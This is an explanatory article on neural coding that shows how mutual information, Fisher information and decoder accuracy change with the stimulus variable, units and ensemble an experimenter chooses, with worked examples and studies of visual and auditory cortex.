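# Which variable does a neural population encode? How information measures depend on the variable the experimenter names

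## What does it mean to say that neurons encode a variable?

Neural coding research studies how the activity of nerve cells relates to what an animal perceives and does. Its findings often have the form "these neurons encode that variable". For example, cells in the visual cortex encode the orientation of edges, and cells in the hippocampus encode the animal's location. To support such a claim, researchers usually show that they can infer the variable's value from the activity, and they measure how well using mutual information, Fisher information or the accuracy of a decoder. Each measure is calculated for a variable the researchers have chosen. Since many properties of a stimulus change together, the same recordings often yield high scores for several of them.

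*High precision coding in visual cortex* (Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues, 2021) is a good example of how researchers come to claim that neurons encode a variable. The researchers showed mice gratings (images of black and white stripes) at a random angle on each trial, and recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1) and neighbouring visual areas. Any single neuron was a poor guide to the angle, because its response to the same grating varied between showings. So the researchers used linear regression to weight each neuron's activity so that weighted sums across all the neurons would track the angle. These sums distinguished a grating at 45° from one at 46° on 95% of the test trials. The discrimination threshold, the smallest difference in angle that the method could reliably detect, was 0.35° in V1, almost 100 times finer than the differences mice detect in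 behavioural tests. It seems natural to conclude that mouse V1 encodes orientation very precisely.

The angle here is the stimulus variable, s, which is the property of the stimulus or situation that the experimenter names as possibly encoded. The population response, r, is the joint activity of the recorded neurons. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two letters and adds n for every other feature that might matter, such as image contrast.

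Any such experiment also has a stimulus ensemble, the set of stimuli and the frequency of each, written p(s). Experimenters choose the ensemble, and their choices vary. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations*, showed mice faint gratings that drifted in one of eight evenly spaced directions. *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1 to efficiently encode the environment* used a uniform distribution of orientations in one condition and a biased one in another, to see how V1 adapts to the statistics of its surroundings.

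Two kinds of model connect s and r. An encoding model, p(r|s), runs from the stimulus to the response: it gives the probability of each pattern of activity when the stimulus has a given value. The simplest version is a tuning curve (a neuron's average firing rate as a function of s) plus some assumption about the noise around that average. A decoding model, p(s|r), runs the other way and gives the probability of each stimulus value once one has seen the response. Bayes' rule connects them:

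$$p(s|r) = \frac{p(r|s)\,p(s)}{p(r)}$$

The stimulus ensemble p(s) is on the right-hand side. So if an experimenter shows vertical gratings more often, the best guess about the stimulus from an ambiguous burst of spikes shifts towards vertical, even if the neurons respond to each grating exactly as before.

### The three measures

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

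$$I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s|r)$$

H(s) is the entropy of s, the uncertainty about the stimulus before anyone looks at the neurons. It equals $-\sum p(s)\log_2 p(s)$, in bits. H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about the stimulus that remains after seeing the response.

In the experiment of Kafashan and colleagues, stripes drifted in one of eight equally likely directions, so the entropy of the direction was log₂ 8 = 3 bits. On average, about 48% of the recorded neurons responded to the orientation of the stripes but not to which way they drifted, and only about 18% had a preferred direction of drift. If a whole population were like the first group, even a noiseless response would leave two opposite directions possible. That is 1 bit of remaining uncertainty, so the mutual information would be 2 bits. If the experimenter had used only two directions, no population could have carried more than 1 bit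 of information about direction.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so I(s;r) = I(r;s). Knowing the response r reduces uncertainty about the stimulus s by the same amount as knowing s reduces uncertainty about r. We therefore can't determine from the mutual information alone that r represents s rather than the reverse.

Fisher information measures how strongly the response distribution changes with a small change in the named variable:

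$$J(s) = E\left[\left(\frac{d}{ds}\log p(r|s)\right)^2\right]$$

The E stands for an average over the responses that occur at that value of s. If a one-degree turn of the grating barely alters the distribution of responses, J is small and the neurons are little help in detecting the turn. The Cramér–Rao bound makes this exact. For any estimate $\hat{s}$ of the stimulus that is unbiased (right on average),

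$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}) \ge \frac{1}{J(s)}$$

Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task on best-encoded stimulus*, give the Fisher information J(s) for a neuron with tuning curve f(s) and Poisson noise, a standard model in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. For spikes counted over a time τ, J(s) = τf′(s)²/f(s). Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second at some angle, and its rate changes by 1 spike per second per degree. Over one second, J is 1/20, or 0.05 per square degree, so no unbiased estimate of the angle from this neuron can have a standard deviation below about 4.5°. For a hundred such neurons with independent noise, the Fisher information adds up to 5 per square degree, and the lower limit falls to about 0.45°.

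By this formula, a neuron's Fisher information is zero at the peak of its tuning curve, where it fires most, because the slope there is zero. The neuron is therefore most useful for fine discrimination on the flanks, where the curve is steeper.

The bound is a lower limit on error, and a population's actual error may be well above it. Yarrow and Seriès point out that Fisher information can be misleading for small populations of noisy neurons, even about which stimulus a neuron is most informative about. In that regime, it can be the stimulus at the peak of the neuron's tuning curve. Fisher information is also local, so it suits fine discrimination along a continuous variable and little else. Noise is also rarely independent across neurons. Kafashan and colleagues found that in mouse V1 each added neuron contributed less information than the one before, and that this decline disappeared when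 they shuffled the trials to remove the correlations.

Decoding accuracy is how often, or how closely, a fitted model recovers the named variable from the response. In *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained decoders on the responses of groups of ten neighbouring neurons in macaque V1. Each decoder distinguished between two orientations, and together the decoders covered all 153 pairs of 18 orientations. They fitted each decoder on nine tenths of the trials and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating until every trial had been tested. Accuracy was the percentage of test trials classified correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

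Two of their five decoders were linear. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds everything up:

$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_N r_N + b$$

To choose between two orientations, a linear decoder picks one if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. Researchers like linear decoders partly because they are easy to fit, and partly because a single later neuron, or a single layer of a network, could plausibly compute such a sum. Pohl and colleagues observe that the decoder then serves both as a tool for measuring a statistical relation and as a hypothesis about how the brain reads the activity.

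A decoder's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. In *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, a linear decoder working from the cells' membrane potentials identified the orientation of gratings only at chance (10%) when their phase (where the stripes fall) varied from trial to trial. When the phase stayed fixed, the same kind of decoder scored about 87%. The membrane potentials carried information about orientation in both cases. But with variable phase, a cell's response to its preferred orientation could be well above or well below its response to the others, so no fixed set of weights could recover orientation.

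A decoder gives a lower bound on the information in r. Pohl and colleagues point out that if a decoder does better on s than on another feature n, r is not necessarily more informative about s, because the decoder may have missed more of the information r carries about n.

These scores also depend on the whole experimental set-up. Kafashan and colleagues converted their Fisher information into a discrimination threshold of about 15° for drift direction, while Stringer and colleagues report 0.35° for orientation in the same area of the same species. The two studies used different stimuli, and Kafashan and colleagues recorded a few hundred neurons at a time, compared with tens of thousands in Stringer and colleagues' study.

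### Where the variable comes in

Mutual information depends on s through the ensemble p(s) and through p(r|s). Fisher information involves a derivative with respect to s, so it has units such as "per square degree". In decoding, s supplies the labels used to train the model and score its answers. In each case the experimenter chooses s before the calculation starts. If one replaced the column of angles in the data file with any other property of the same trials, the same code would still return a number, often a different one, and no term in any of the formulas depends on whether the new column was a sensible choice.

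Pohl and colleagues describe two ways researchers approach this choice. Some fix s and search for r. To find where the brain represents faces, for example, they compare areas until they find one whose activity differs between faces and other objects. Zhu and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale in macaques. They kept orientation as the variable and found that, in most recordings, it could be decoded better from neurons in the middle layers of V1 than from those above or below.

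Others fix r and search for s. The classic example is mapping a V1 neuron's receptive field, where the experimenter records from a cell and tries stimuli until it responds. A newer example is *Cortical recurrence supports resilience to sensory variance in the primary visual cortex*, in which the researchers varied the stimuli's average orientation and the spread of orientations around it. They trained classifiers on separate groups of V1 neurons to find out whether each group carried the orientation, the spread or the combination.

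Fixing r seems the safer design because it compares several candidate variables, but the comparison covers only those the experimenter lists. A search over orientation, spread and their combination can only select one of those three, so it would miss a fourth property that is closely correlated with the selected one.

### What a good score shows

A high score on any of these measures shows that r is informative about s, but not that s is the variable the population encodes, if that phrase is meant to single out one variable.

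One reason is that a population can be informative about many things at once. In *Independent Encoding of Orientation and Mean Luminance by Mouse Visual Cortex*, O'Shea, Wei and Priebe (2026) showed mice the same gratings in light as dim as a rural night and as bright as the midday sun. Earlier work had found that one can decode orientation from mouse V1 in the same way at both light levels, but V1's responses also differed by light level. Across 21,792 cells in 10 mice, a linear method separated dim trials from bright ones with an average d′ of 4.33. (d′ is the distance between two sets of responses relative to their trial-to-trial spread, and a value above 4 means almost no overlap.) The weighted sums of responses that track orientation and luminance were also close to independent of each other. "V1 encodes orientation" and "V1 encodes mean luminance" are therefore both true of this population,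 as long as "encodes" means only "is informative about".

In that experiment the two variables changed separately, so one could test each while holding the other constant, but often the variables change together. According to the public description of the data from the mouse experiment, *Recordings of ~20,000 neurons from V1 in response to oriented stimuli*, each stimulus set is a single image or movie that the experimenters rotated to a random angle on each trial. When the stimulus is one still image, the angle also determines the brightness at every point on the screen. A decoder that distinguishes 45° from 46° in such a set therefore also distinguishes two patterns of bright and dark points, and its score is equally good evidence for either description.

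Pohl and colleagues make the same point with apples. Suppose an experimenter looks for a neural representation of ripeness using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red and whose unripe ones are green. A response that tracks only colour will look like a response to ripeness until the experimenter adds a variety that can be ripe and green. Their framework has separate measures for such cases, called sensitivity, specificity and invariance, but these also depend on which features the analysis includes.

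A good score also doesn't show whether the animal uses the information. Mice behave as if they cannot see differences that are easy to decode from their V1 activity. Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the gratings study, rejects the assumption that an animal can distinguish whatever its neurons distinguish (Janelia Research Campus, *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, 2021). Stringer and colleagues leave open the possibility that mice use the fine detail for something other than the tested behaviour.

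Many neuroscientists mean more by "represents" than "is informative about", and two terms from philosophy help explain the difference. The content of a representation is what it is about, as distinct from the physical state that carries it. Misrepresentation happens when a representation occurs but what it represents is not the case, as when someone who is bad at identifying trees mistakes a hornbeam for a beech. Pohl and colleagues use a similar beech example to explain why a representation of tree species may carry rather little information about tree species. But noisy neurons or a badly chosen s would also lower the measured information. We can count a particular response as a mistake, rather than as an accurate response to a broader class of beech-like trees, only if we have already decided what its content is.

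So any claim that a population encodes a variable raises two questions. Experimenters can ask which of the variables that fit the recordings the data favour, and what further data would separate the rest. The second question, which would remain even if they had every recording they wanted, is what would make one of those variables the right one, so that the neurons could misrepresent it.

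## How do the measures change when a different variable is named?

When an experimenter names a different variable for the same recordings, the effect on the scores depends on how the new variable relates to the old one. The new variable may be the same quantity in different units, a separate quantity correlated with the first, or one of several that change together whenever the stimulus does.

### The same quantity in other units

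Sound pressure, for example, has a value p in pascals and a value θ = 20 log₁₀(p/p₀) in decibels, where p₀ is 20 micropascals. Each value of p gives a different value of θ, so changing from p to θ is a one-to-one relabelling.

Mutual information stays the same under any such change. With a finite set of stimuli this is easy to see, because mutual information depends only on the table of joint probabilities of stimuli and responses, and new row headings leave every entry as it was. If Kafashan and colleagues had numbered their eight drift directions in a random order, or named them after eight colours, the responses would have carried exactly as many bits about the new labels. For a continuous variable, the formula is

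$$I(s;r) = \iint p(s,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}\,ds\,dr$$

Stretching the scale of s multiplies p(s,r) and p(s) by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction. *Estimating Mutual Information* sketches the proof for smooth invertible changes to either variable, and *Beyond Normal* (2023) extends it to any continuous change that never merges two values.

Statisticians usually consider this invariance a virtue. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) lists it among the attractions of mutual information as a measure of dependence, since measures based on correlation generally lack it. But it also means that mutual information is exactly the same for size, the logarithm of size, and a scrambled list that assigns each size its own arbitrary number. Mutual information therefore gives no reason, however much data one collects, to say that neurons encode one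 of these rather than another.

The invariance applies to the average over all stimuli. Researchers often want to know which stimuli a neuron is most informative about, so they split the mutual information into a contribution i(s) from each stimulus, with the contributions averaging to the total. *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models* (2025) points out that infinitely many functions i(s) meet this condition. In *Coordinate invariance as a fundamental constraint*, Kostal and D'Onofrio (2018) show that the choice matters, using a standard model of a nerve fibre in a cat's ear that responds best to 8 kHz tones. With tone levels spread around 55 dB, the fibre's firing rate r carries 1.19 bits about the level. One popular version of i(s) is the overall entropy of the responses minus their entropy at the given level. Between 40 and 60 dB, this quantity falls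 as the tone gets louder. If the response is recorded as 1/r instead of r, no information is lost, but the quantity rises over the same range, and the least informative tone becomes roughly the most informative one. Kostal and D'Onofrio prove that, within a broad class of formulas, only one version of i(s) stays the same when both variables are relabelled: the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the responses to s and the responses to the whole ensemble of stimuli.

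### Fisher information and the choice of scale

Fisher information changes with the units even for a fixed stimulus. It contains the square of a derivative with respect to s, so by the chain rule

$$J_{\text{new}} = \frac{J_{\text{old}}}{(d\,\text{new}/d\,\text{old})^2}$$

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, write the same law as $\sqrt{J_{\text{old}}}\,d\,\text{old} = \sqrt{J_{\text{new}}}\,d\,\text{new}$. Each side is roughly the number of distinguishable steps in a small stretch of the stimulus range. Changing the units changes the number of steps per unit but not the total in the stretch.

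For sound, dθ/dp = 20/(p ln 10), or about 8.69/p. Suppose a population's accuracy is constant in decibels, with J(θ) = 1 per square decibel at every level. Then no unbiased estimate of the level can have a standard deviation below 1 dB, whether the sound is loud or quiet. Converting to pressure gives

$$J(p) = J(\theta)\left(\frac{d\theta}{dp}\right)^2 \approx \frac{75.4}{p^2}$$

At 2 millipascals (40 dB) the smallest possible standard deviation is 0.23 millipascals, and at 20 millipascals (60 dB) it is 2.3 millipascals. So the same neurons are equally accurate at both levels when the error is measured in decibels, but ten times less accurate at the louder level when it is measured in millipascals.

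Kostal and Lansky (2015), in *Coding accuracy is not fully determined by the neuronal model*, found that changing the unit from decibels to pascals can reverse the conclusion about whether a nerve fibre encodes loud or quiet tones more precisely. They used the same model of the cat's nerve fibre, with Poisson spike counts over half a second, and calculated its Fisher information for tones between 25 and 47 dB. The information peaks at 44.8 dB, near the loud end of the range, when calculated in decibels, but at 0.62 millipascals (29.8 dB), near the quiet end, when calculated in pascals.

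The two calculations don't contradict each other. For a given spike count, the most likely stimulus in decibels converts exactly to the most likely stimulus in pascals. Kostal and Lansky's point is that the choice of unit changes which errors count as large. In decibels, an error of a tenth of a millipascal is large for a very quiet tone but trivial for a loud one.

Kostal (2016), in *Stimulus reference frame and neural coding precision*, proves that the freedom is almost unlimited. For any model neuron with positive Fisher information, and more or less any smooth positive curve one cares to draw, some increasing relabelling of the stimulus gives the Fisher information that shape, up to a constant factor. The proof relies on the conserved quantity above. Since the integral of √J over the whole range is fixed, one can stretch the scale wherever the curve should be low and compress it wherever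 the curve should be high. The scale

$$\varphi(s) = \int_{s_{\min}}^{s}\sqrt{J(z)}\,dz$$

makes the Fisher information equal to 1 everywhere.

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory neurons adapt to the statistics of the stimuli they meet, so researchers often check whether Fisher information is highest for the most frequent stimuli. The result of this test depends on how the stimulus is labelled, because relabelling changes the Fisher information and the probability density of the stimuli by different factors. Kostal took a model of a rat's smell receptor neuron and deliberately chose a distribution of odour concentrations that did not match its Fisher information. After a suitable change of units, the two curves coincided exactly. The only relation that relabelling cannot create or destroy is a stimulus density proportional to √J (the Jeffreys prior), because density and √J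 change by the same factor.

Kostal and Lansky propose measuring stimuli on the psychophysical scale, on which equal steps correspond to equal steps in perceived intensity. The smallest noticeable difference is then the same size everywhere, so it makes sense to compare accuracy between stimuli. In *Coding accuracy on the psychophysical scale* (2016), they re-plotted Watkins and Barbour's measurements from the auditory cortex of marmosets. The tones ranged from −15 to 105 dB, and those in a 20 dB band were played more often than the rest. In decibels, the neurons seemed to adapt poorly when the band was quiet. With the band centred at 5 dB, the highest Fisher information inside it was 0.46 of the highest value anywhere. On a perceptual scale that the physicist R. R. Riesz had proposed in 1928, the ratio was 1, and it was also 1 for bands centred at 25, 45 and 65 dB. The apparently poor adaptation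 could therefore be a consequence of measuring in decibels rather than a biological limitation.

The proposed scale comes from Riesz's measurements of human listeners, and in a 2026 talk, *The role of stimulus parameterization in neural information and coding accuracy*, Kostal himself questions its relevance to other species. He also suggests calculating the noticeable difference from the neurons, which would avoid this problem but gives the scale φ above. Fisher information is constant on that scale by construction, leaving no differences between stimuli to compare. A psychophysical scale provides an independent check only if someone measures it in behaviour, and using it assumes that the recorded neurons serve the perception in question.

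Changing a variable's units doesn't change the ratio of two populations' Fisher information at any single stimulus value, because it multiplies both by the same factor. *Developmental auditory deprivation in one ear impairs brainstem binaural processing* compares animals that had early hearing loss in one ear with normal controls. Neurons in the controls could discriminate changes of about 2.6 dB in the level difference between the ears, while neurons in the other group needed 4–5 dB. Using pressure ratios instead wouldn't change which group does better at a given level difference. Fisher information about two different variables can't be compared directly, because the units differ. For example, 5 per square degree of orientation is neither more nor less than 5 per square unit of luminance.

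It may seem odd that Fisher information depends on the units when researchers use it to approximate mutual information, which doesn't. When noise is low, the approximation is

$$I(s;r) \approx H(s) + \frac{1}{2}\int p(s)\,\log_2\frac{J(s)}{2\pi e}\,ds$$

For a continuous variable, the entropy H(s) also depends on the units, and the two changes cancel (Kostal and Lansky, 2015). *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) found that the formula came within 1% of the mutual information from direct simulations for several natural stimulus attributes.

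### Why a linear decoder's score changes

Relabelling also affects many decoding scores. Let x be a normally distributed stimulus variable with variance 1, and let the response be r = x + noise, where the noise is normal, independent of x and has variance 0.25. The best linear decoder recovers 80% of the variance of x. If the experimenter instead names x³, a one-to-one relabelling of x, the best linear decoder recovers only 48% of its variance, although r carries as many bits about x³ as about x.

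Part of the drop occurs because the decoder is linear, and a straight line fits a cubic curve poorly. The rest comes from scoring by squared error. Cubing x magnifies its extreme values, so the error depends mostly on a few trials, and even an ideal nonlinear decoder would recover only 68% of the variance of x³. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010) makes the general point that relabelling variables can change their linear correlation but not their mutual information.

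To conclude that neurons encode whichever of size and log size a linear decoder recovers better, we must further assume that whatever reads the population computes a weighted sum, and we need a reason to score errors on one scale rather than another. The advantage disappears if the decoder only has to name a category. For example, x and x³ always have the same sign, so a decoder that guesses that sign from the sign of r is right 85.2% of the time for both.

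### A correlated variable

Changing units doesn't change the facts about the stimulus. A more serious change is to name a different property of the world, y, that correlates with x. For example, x might be the brightness of an image and y the height of the sun. The population is still r = x + noise, and y is also normal with variance 1. y affects the response only through its relation to x.

The mutual information between two jointly normal variables depends only on their variances and covariance. *Explicit Mutual Information Maximization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives the general formula in terms of determinants, which for two single variables with correlation c reduces to

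$$I = -\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1-c^2)$$

The variance of r is 1.25, so the squared correlation between x and r is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and I(x;r) = 1.161 bits. If y has correlation ρ with x, its squared correlation with r is 0.8ρ². The chance of guessing a variable's sign correctly from the sign of r is 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, where c is the variable's correlation with r. These formulas give the following scores.

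| Named variable | Mutual information with r | Sign guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.161 bits | 85.2% |
| y, with correlation 0.99 to x | 1.106 bits | 84.6% |
| y, with correlation 0.9 to x | 0.753 bits | 79.8% |

An experimenter who had considered only y would get 1.106 bits and nearly 85% accuracy, and could reasonably report that the population encodes y. The experimenter could not tell from those two numbers that the neurons are connected to y only through x.

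The two variables differ in what they add to each other. Conditional mutual information, written I(y;r|x), is the information that y and r share once x is known. In this example it is zero. At any fixed value of x, the response varies only because of the noise, and the noise is independent of y, so learning y tells us nothing more about r. To find the reverse quantity, one can add up the information in both variables in either order:

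$$I(x;r) + I(y;r|x) = I(y;r) + I(x;r|y)$$

Since I(y;r|x) = 0, I(x;r|y) is the difference between the two scores in the table. It is 0.408 bits when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.055 bits when it is 0.99.

In principle, the data favour x, because y adds no information about the response once x is known, whereas x still adds 0.055 bits once y is known. But such a small difference is hard to detect. Because x and y have a correlation of 0.99, x varies around the value expected from y with a standard deviation of only 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the noise in the response. The signs of x and y differ on about 4.5% of trials, and only those trials can separate the two sign decoders. By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need about 9,000 trials for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between their accuracies, which are 85.2% for x and 84.6% for y.

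A more efficient test would measure the correlation between x and r after removing what y predicts, which is about 0.27 here. Roughly 100 trials would then be enough, if the relation is linear and the experimenter knows x exactly. But suppose the record of x contains a random error with a standard deviation of 14% of x's own, perhaps because the animal's eyes moved a little. The recorded x then has a correlation of 0.99 with the true x, the same as y does. Both recorded variables give 1.106 bits, and each appears to add a little information to the other. With a slightly larger error, y gives more information than the recorded x, even though the neurons respond only to x. More trials of the same kind won't correct this. An experimenter would have to vary x and y separately or measure x better.

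### Why the nearer cause never scores lower

The Gaussian example is one case of a general result, the data processing inequality. If y affects r only through x, then

$$I(y;r) \le I(x;r)$$

In the equation above, I(y;r|x) is zero whenever r depends on y only through x, and I(x;r|y) cannot be negative, so I(x;r) must be at least as large as I(y;r). This result does not require normal distributions or linear responses.

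A distant object affects the light on the retina, which affects the activity of the retina's output cells, which in turn affects a population in the cortex. If each link affects the later ones only through the next link, the retinal image carries at least as much information about the cortical response as the object does, and the retina's output carries at least as much as the image. This inequality is an obvious problem for any theory that neurons represent whatever they share the most information with.

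If y is calculated from x, for example by rounding it or sorting it into categories, then y cannot share more information with r than x does. *On the Estimation of Mutual Information* (2019) makes the related point that dropping variables from a description can only reduce the measured dependence. A list of the brightness at every point on the screen will therefore share at least as much information with r as orientation, object category or any other property that can be calculated from the image, but few people would conclude that every visual area encodes that list.

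The inequality holds for mutual information but not necessarily for the score of a particular decoder. If r = x³ + noise and the distant cause y equals x³, a linear decoder does better on y, although x is the nearer cause and both have the same mutual information with r. Estimates of mutual information from limited data can also violate the inequality.

### Several variables that change together

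So far the population has responded to one variable, but real neurons usually respond to several. *Cortical encoding of pitch* describes an experiment with ferrets in which the researchers varied the pitch, timbre and location of artificial vowels, using four values of each. It reports that two or more of these features affected the responses of 65% of the neurons in auditory cortex, and that 23% were tuned to just one.

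With several stimulus variables, Fisher information becomes a matrix. For two features a and b it has the entries

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} J_{aa} & J_{ab} \\ J_{ab} & J_{bb} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{ij} = E\left[\frac{\partial \log p(r|a,b)}{\partial i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(r|a,b)}{\partial j}\right]$$

where i and j each stand for a or b. The diagonal entries describe what happens when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. In an experiment, though, the stimuli often follow a path along which both change. If a and b change at rates v = (da/ds, db/ds) as the experimenter turns some control s, the Fisher information about s is

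$$J(s) = v^{\top} J\, v = v_a^2 J_{aa} + 2 v_a v_b J_{ab} + v_b^2 J_{bb}$$

*Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* uses the same expression as the squared distance between neighbouring images, as the retina's responses distinguish them.

Suppose a is the size of a bright disc and b is the total light it gives off. The population is sensitive to light but not to size, so J = diag(0, 9), meaning that J_aa and J_ab are 0 and J_bb is 9. The experimenter names size as the variable and shows larger and larger discs of the same brightness. Over the small range of the experiment, each unit of size adds a unit of light, so v = (1, 1) and the formula gives 9. The experimenter would report a Fisher information of 9 about size, and a smallest possible standard deviation of a third of a unit. With the light held constant, the Fisher information about size is actually 0. If each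 unit of size added two units of light, the reported figure would be 36, because it depends on how much the light increases with size in the stimuli as well as on the neurons' sensitivity to light.

A second error can arise even when the stimuli vary only one feature at a time. Suppose a single neuron's response is a + b + noise, with noise variance 1, so that all four entries of its Fisher matrix are 1. The neuron is informative about a if b is known, but if b is unknown, the neuron alone can't be used to estimate a, because a rise in the response could come from either feature. The information about a is then J_aa − J_ab²/J_bb, which is 0 here. Benichoux, Brown and colleagues (2017) argue in *Representation of Multidimensional Stimuli* that one-dimensional analyses overestimate the acuity of neurons for this reason. They developed measures based on Fisher information for stimuli with several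 dimensions and applied them to auditory midbrain neurons in chinchillas and guinea pigs. These neurons respond to both the location and the level of a sound, but because their tuning varied, the population could still represent location robustly when the level changed.

This remedy requires a list of the features that matter. Wilke and Eurich (1999), in *What Does a Neuron Talk About?*, considered what one can say when the list is incomplete. In their model, neurons fire independently and respond to D features, of which the experimenter knows only d. The neurons all have the same tuning width σᵢ for feature i, and their preferred values cover the space evenly. The Fisher information about a known feature is then

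$$J_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k\right) X$$

where X depends on the density of neurons, their firing and their tuning widths for all the unknown features. Broad tuning to an unknown feature raises J_i, because more neurons respond to any given stimulus. An experimenter who doesn't know X can't work out how accurately the population encodes even the known features.

However, X cancels when comparing two known features. If a population has tuning widths of 2 and 6 for the two features, the smallest possible squared errors are in the ratio 4 to 36, or 1 to 9, whatever else the neurons respond to. Wilke and Eurich suggest using these ratios to form hypotheses about function. For example, a class of neurons that encodes location much more accurately than shape probably helps to locate things. The ratios are useful, but they depend on the choice of units. The model uses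 a fixed system of units for all features, and comparing accuracy for location and shape means little until someone specifies how many degrees of location are equivalent to one unit of shape.

Adding more features does not always help either. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) used Fisher information to match neural populations from mouse visual cortex, based on their responses to gratings with three controlled properties. In the comparison of visual areas, the best match was correct 45.8% of the time with all three properties, and 50.0% or 48.6% of the time with two different pairs. The differences are small, but they show that the result of comparing two populations can depend on which properties the researchers name.

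### A different set of stimuli

Even with the neurons and the list of variables fixed, the ranking of the variables can depend on the stimulus ensemble. Take the same neuron, r = a + b + noise, with noise variance 1, and let a and b vary independently with normal distributions. In one laboratory, the stimuli vary widely in a, with variance 4, and less in b, with variance 1. The variance of r is then 6. Once a is known, a variance of 2 remains, so

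$$I(a;r) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{6}{2} = 0.79 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(b;r) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{6}{5} = 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

A second laboratory swaps the two variances and gets the opposite result. The two laboratories could disagree about which variable the neuron mainly encodes, although the neuron responds to any given stimulus in the same way in both.

The full Fisher matrix would not show this reversal, because it depends only on how the responses change around a given stimulus. But the reversal reappears if each laboratory analyses one variable and treats the other as part of the noise. The Fisher information about a is 1/2 in the first laboratory, where b adds little variance, and 1/5 in the second.

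Fisher information doesn't depend on the ensemble, but it also doesn't capture differences between distant stimuli. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, compare a neuron whose rate rises steadily across the stimulus range with one whose rate rises to a peak and then falls equally steeply. With the same Gaussian noise, the two have identical Fisher information at every stimulus. The first carries more mutual information, because a moderate rate from the second could mean a stimulus on either side of the peak. Azeglio and colleagues therefore combine Fisher information over many degrees of blurring of the stimulus, and weight the result by the ensemble so that it adds up to the mutual information. In their model of two neurons responding to a two-dimensional stimulus, this combined measure changes with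 the distribution of stimuli. When the stimuli lie mostly along a curved ridge instead of covering the space evenly, the directions that contribute most information line up with the ridge, even though the neurons are unchanged.

Changing the ensemble cannot reverse every ranking. If y affects the response only through x, the data processing inequality holds for every ensemble, so y can carry as much information about the response as x but never more. Two variables can switch ranks only if each has some influence on the response that does not pass through the other, or if both are proxies for a third, unnamed variable.

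The size of the effect varies in practice. *Neurons in primary auditory cortex represent sound source location* compared how much information the same neurons carried about location when the sounds were broadband noise and when they contained only some frequencies. The information was about the same for low-pass and band-pass noise as for broadband noise, and 5.2% lower for high-pass noise. This was a modest change, in a case where the sounds differed but the named variable was still location.

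## When have neuroscientists named the wrong variable, or been unable to choose?

### Features that go together in photographs

Some areas of the human brain respond more strongly to pictures of places than to pictures of objects, and researchers have disagreed about what these areas encode. Some have proposed Fourier power, which describes how much coarse and fine detail an image has at each orientation. Others have proposed the distance from the viewer to the things in the scene, or the categories of those things, such as buildings, water or sky. Experiments support each of these proposals.

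Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, tested all three on the same recordings. Four people looked at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The researchers described each photograph by nine numbers for its Fourier power, by one of five distance bands based on people's ratings, and by which of 19 object categories it contained. For each voxel (a block of brain tissue 2–3 mm across), they used each description to fit a separate linear encoding model to the responses to 1,260 of the photographs, then tested how well each model predicted the responses to the other 126.

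All three models made accurate predictions in all three scene areas studied. The category model did best in two of them, but in the third it was not reliably better than the distance model.

To find out whether the models were predicting the same part of the response, Lescroart and colleagues used variance partitioning. Let R²_A be the share of the response variance that model A predicts, R²_B the share that model B predicts, and R²_AB the share that a model with both sets of features predicts. Then

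$$\text{unique to A} = R^2_{AB} - R^2_B, \qquad \text{unique to B} = R^2_{AB} - R^2_A, \qquad \text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB}$$

In the earlier Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.9, x alone predicts 80% of the variance of the response, y alone predicts 64.8%, and the two together still predict 80%. So 15.2% is unique to x, nothing is unique to y, and 64.8% is shared. "Shared" here means that the analysis can't assign this variance to either variable. It doesn't mean that the population responds to both, since in this example all of the variance comes from x.

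Lescroart and colleagues compared three models of responses in the scene areas, based on Fourier power, distance and object category. They found that most of the variance any one model explained was shared by all three. Only the object category model explained any variance that the other two did not.

Although object category came out slightly ahead, Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for favouring any of the three models, because the ranking varied between the four people. Measurement error is another reason for caution, as it was in the Gaussian example. The distance bands came from three people's judgments of images they saw for 300 milliseconds each. A finer measure of distance might explain some of what only category explains now.

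The same variance partitioning analysis gave much clearer results in other areas. In V1, only Fourier power explained any unique variance. That is a reason to doubt that V1 encodes fruit, even though photographs of fruit and vegetables produced above-average responses there. Object category was the only variable that explained unique variance in an area that responds to faces.

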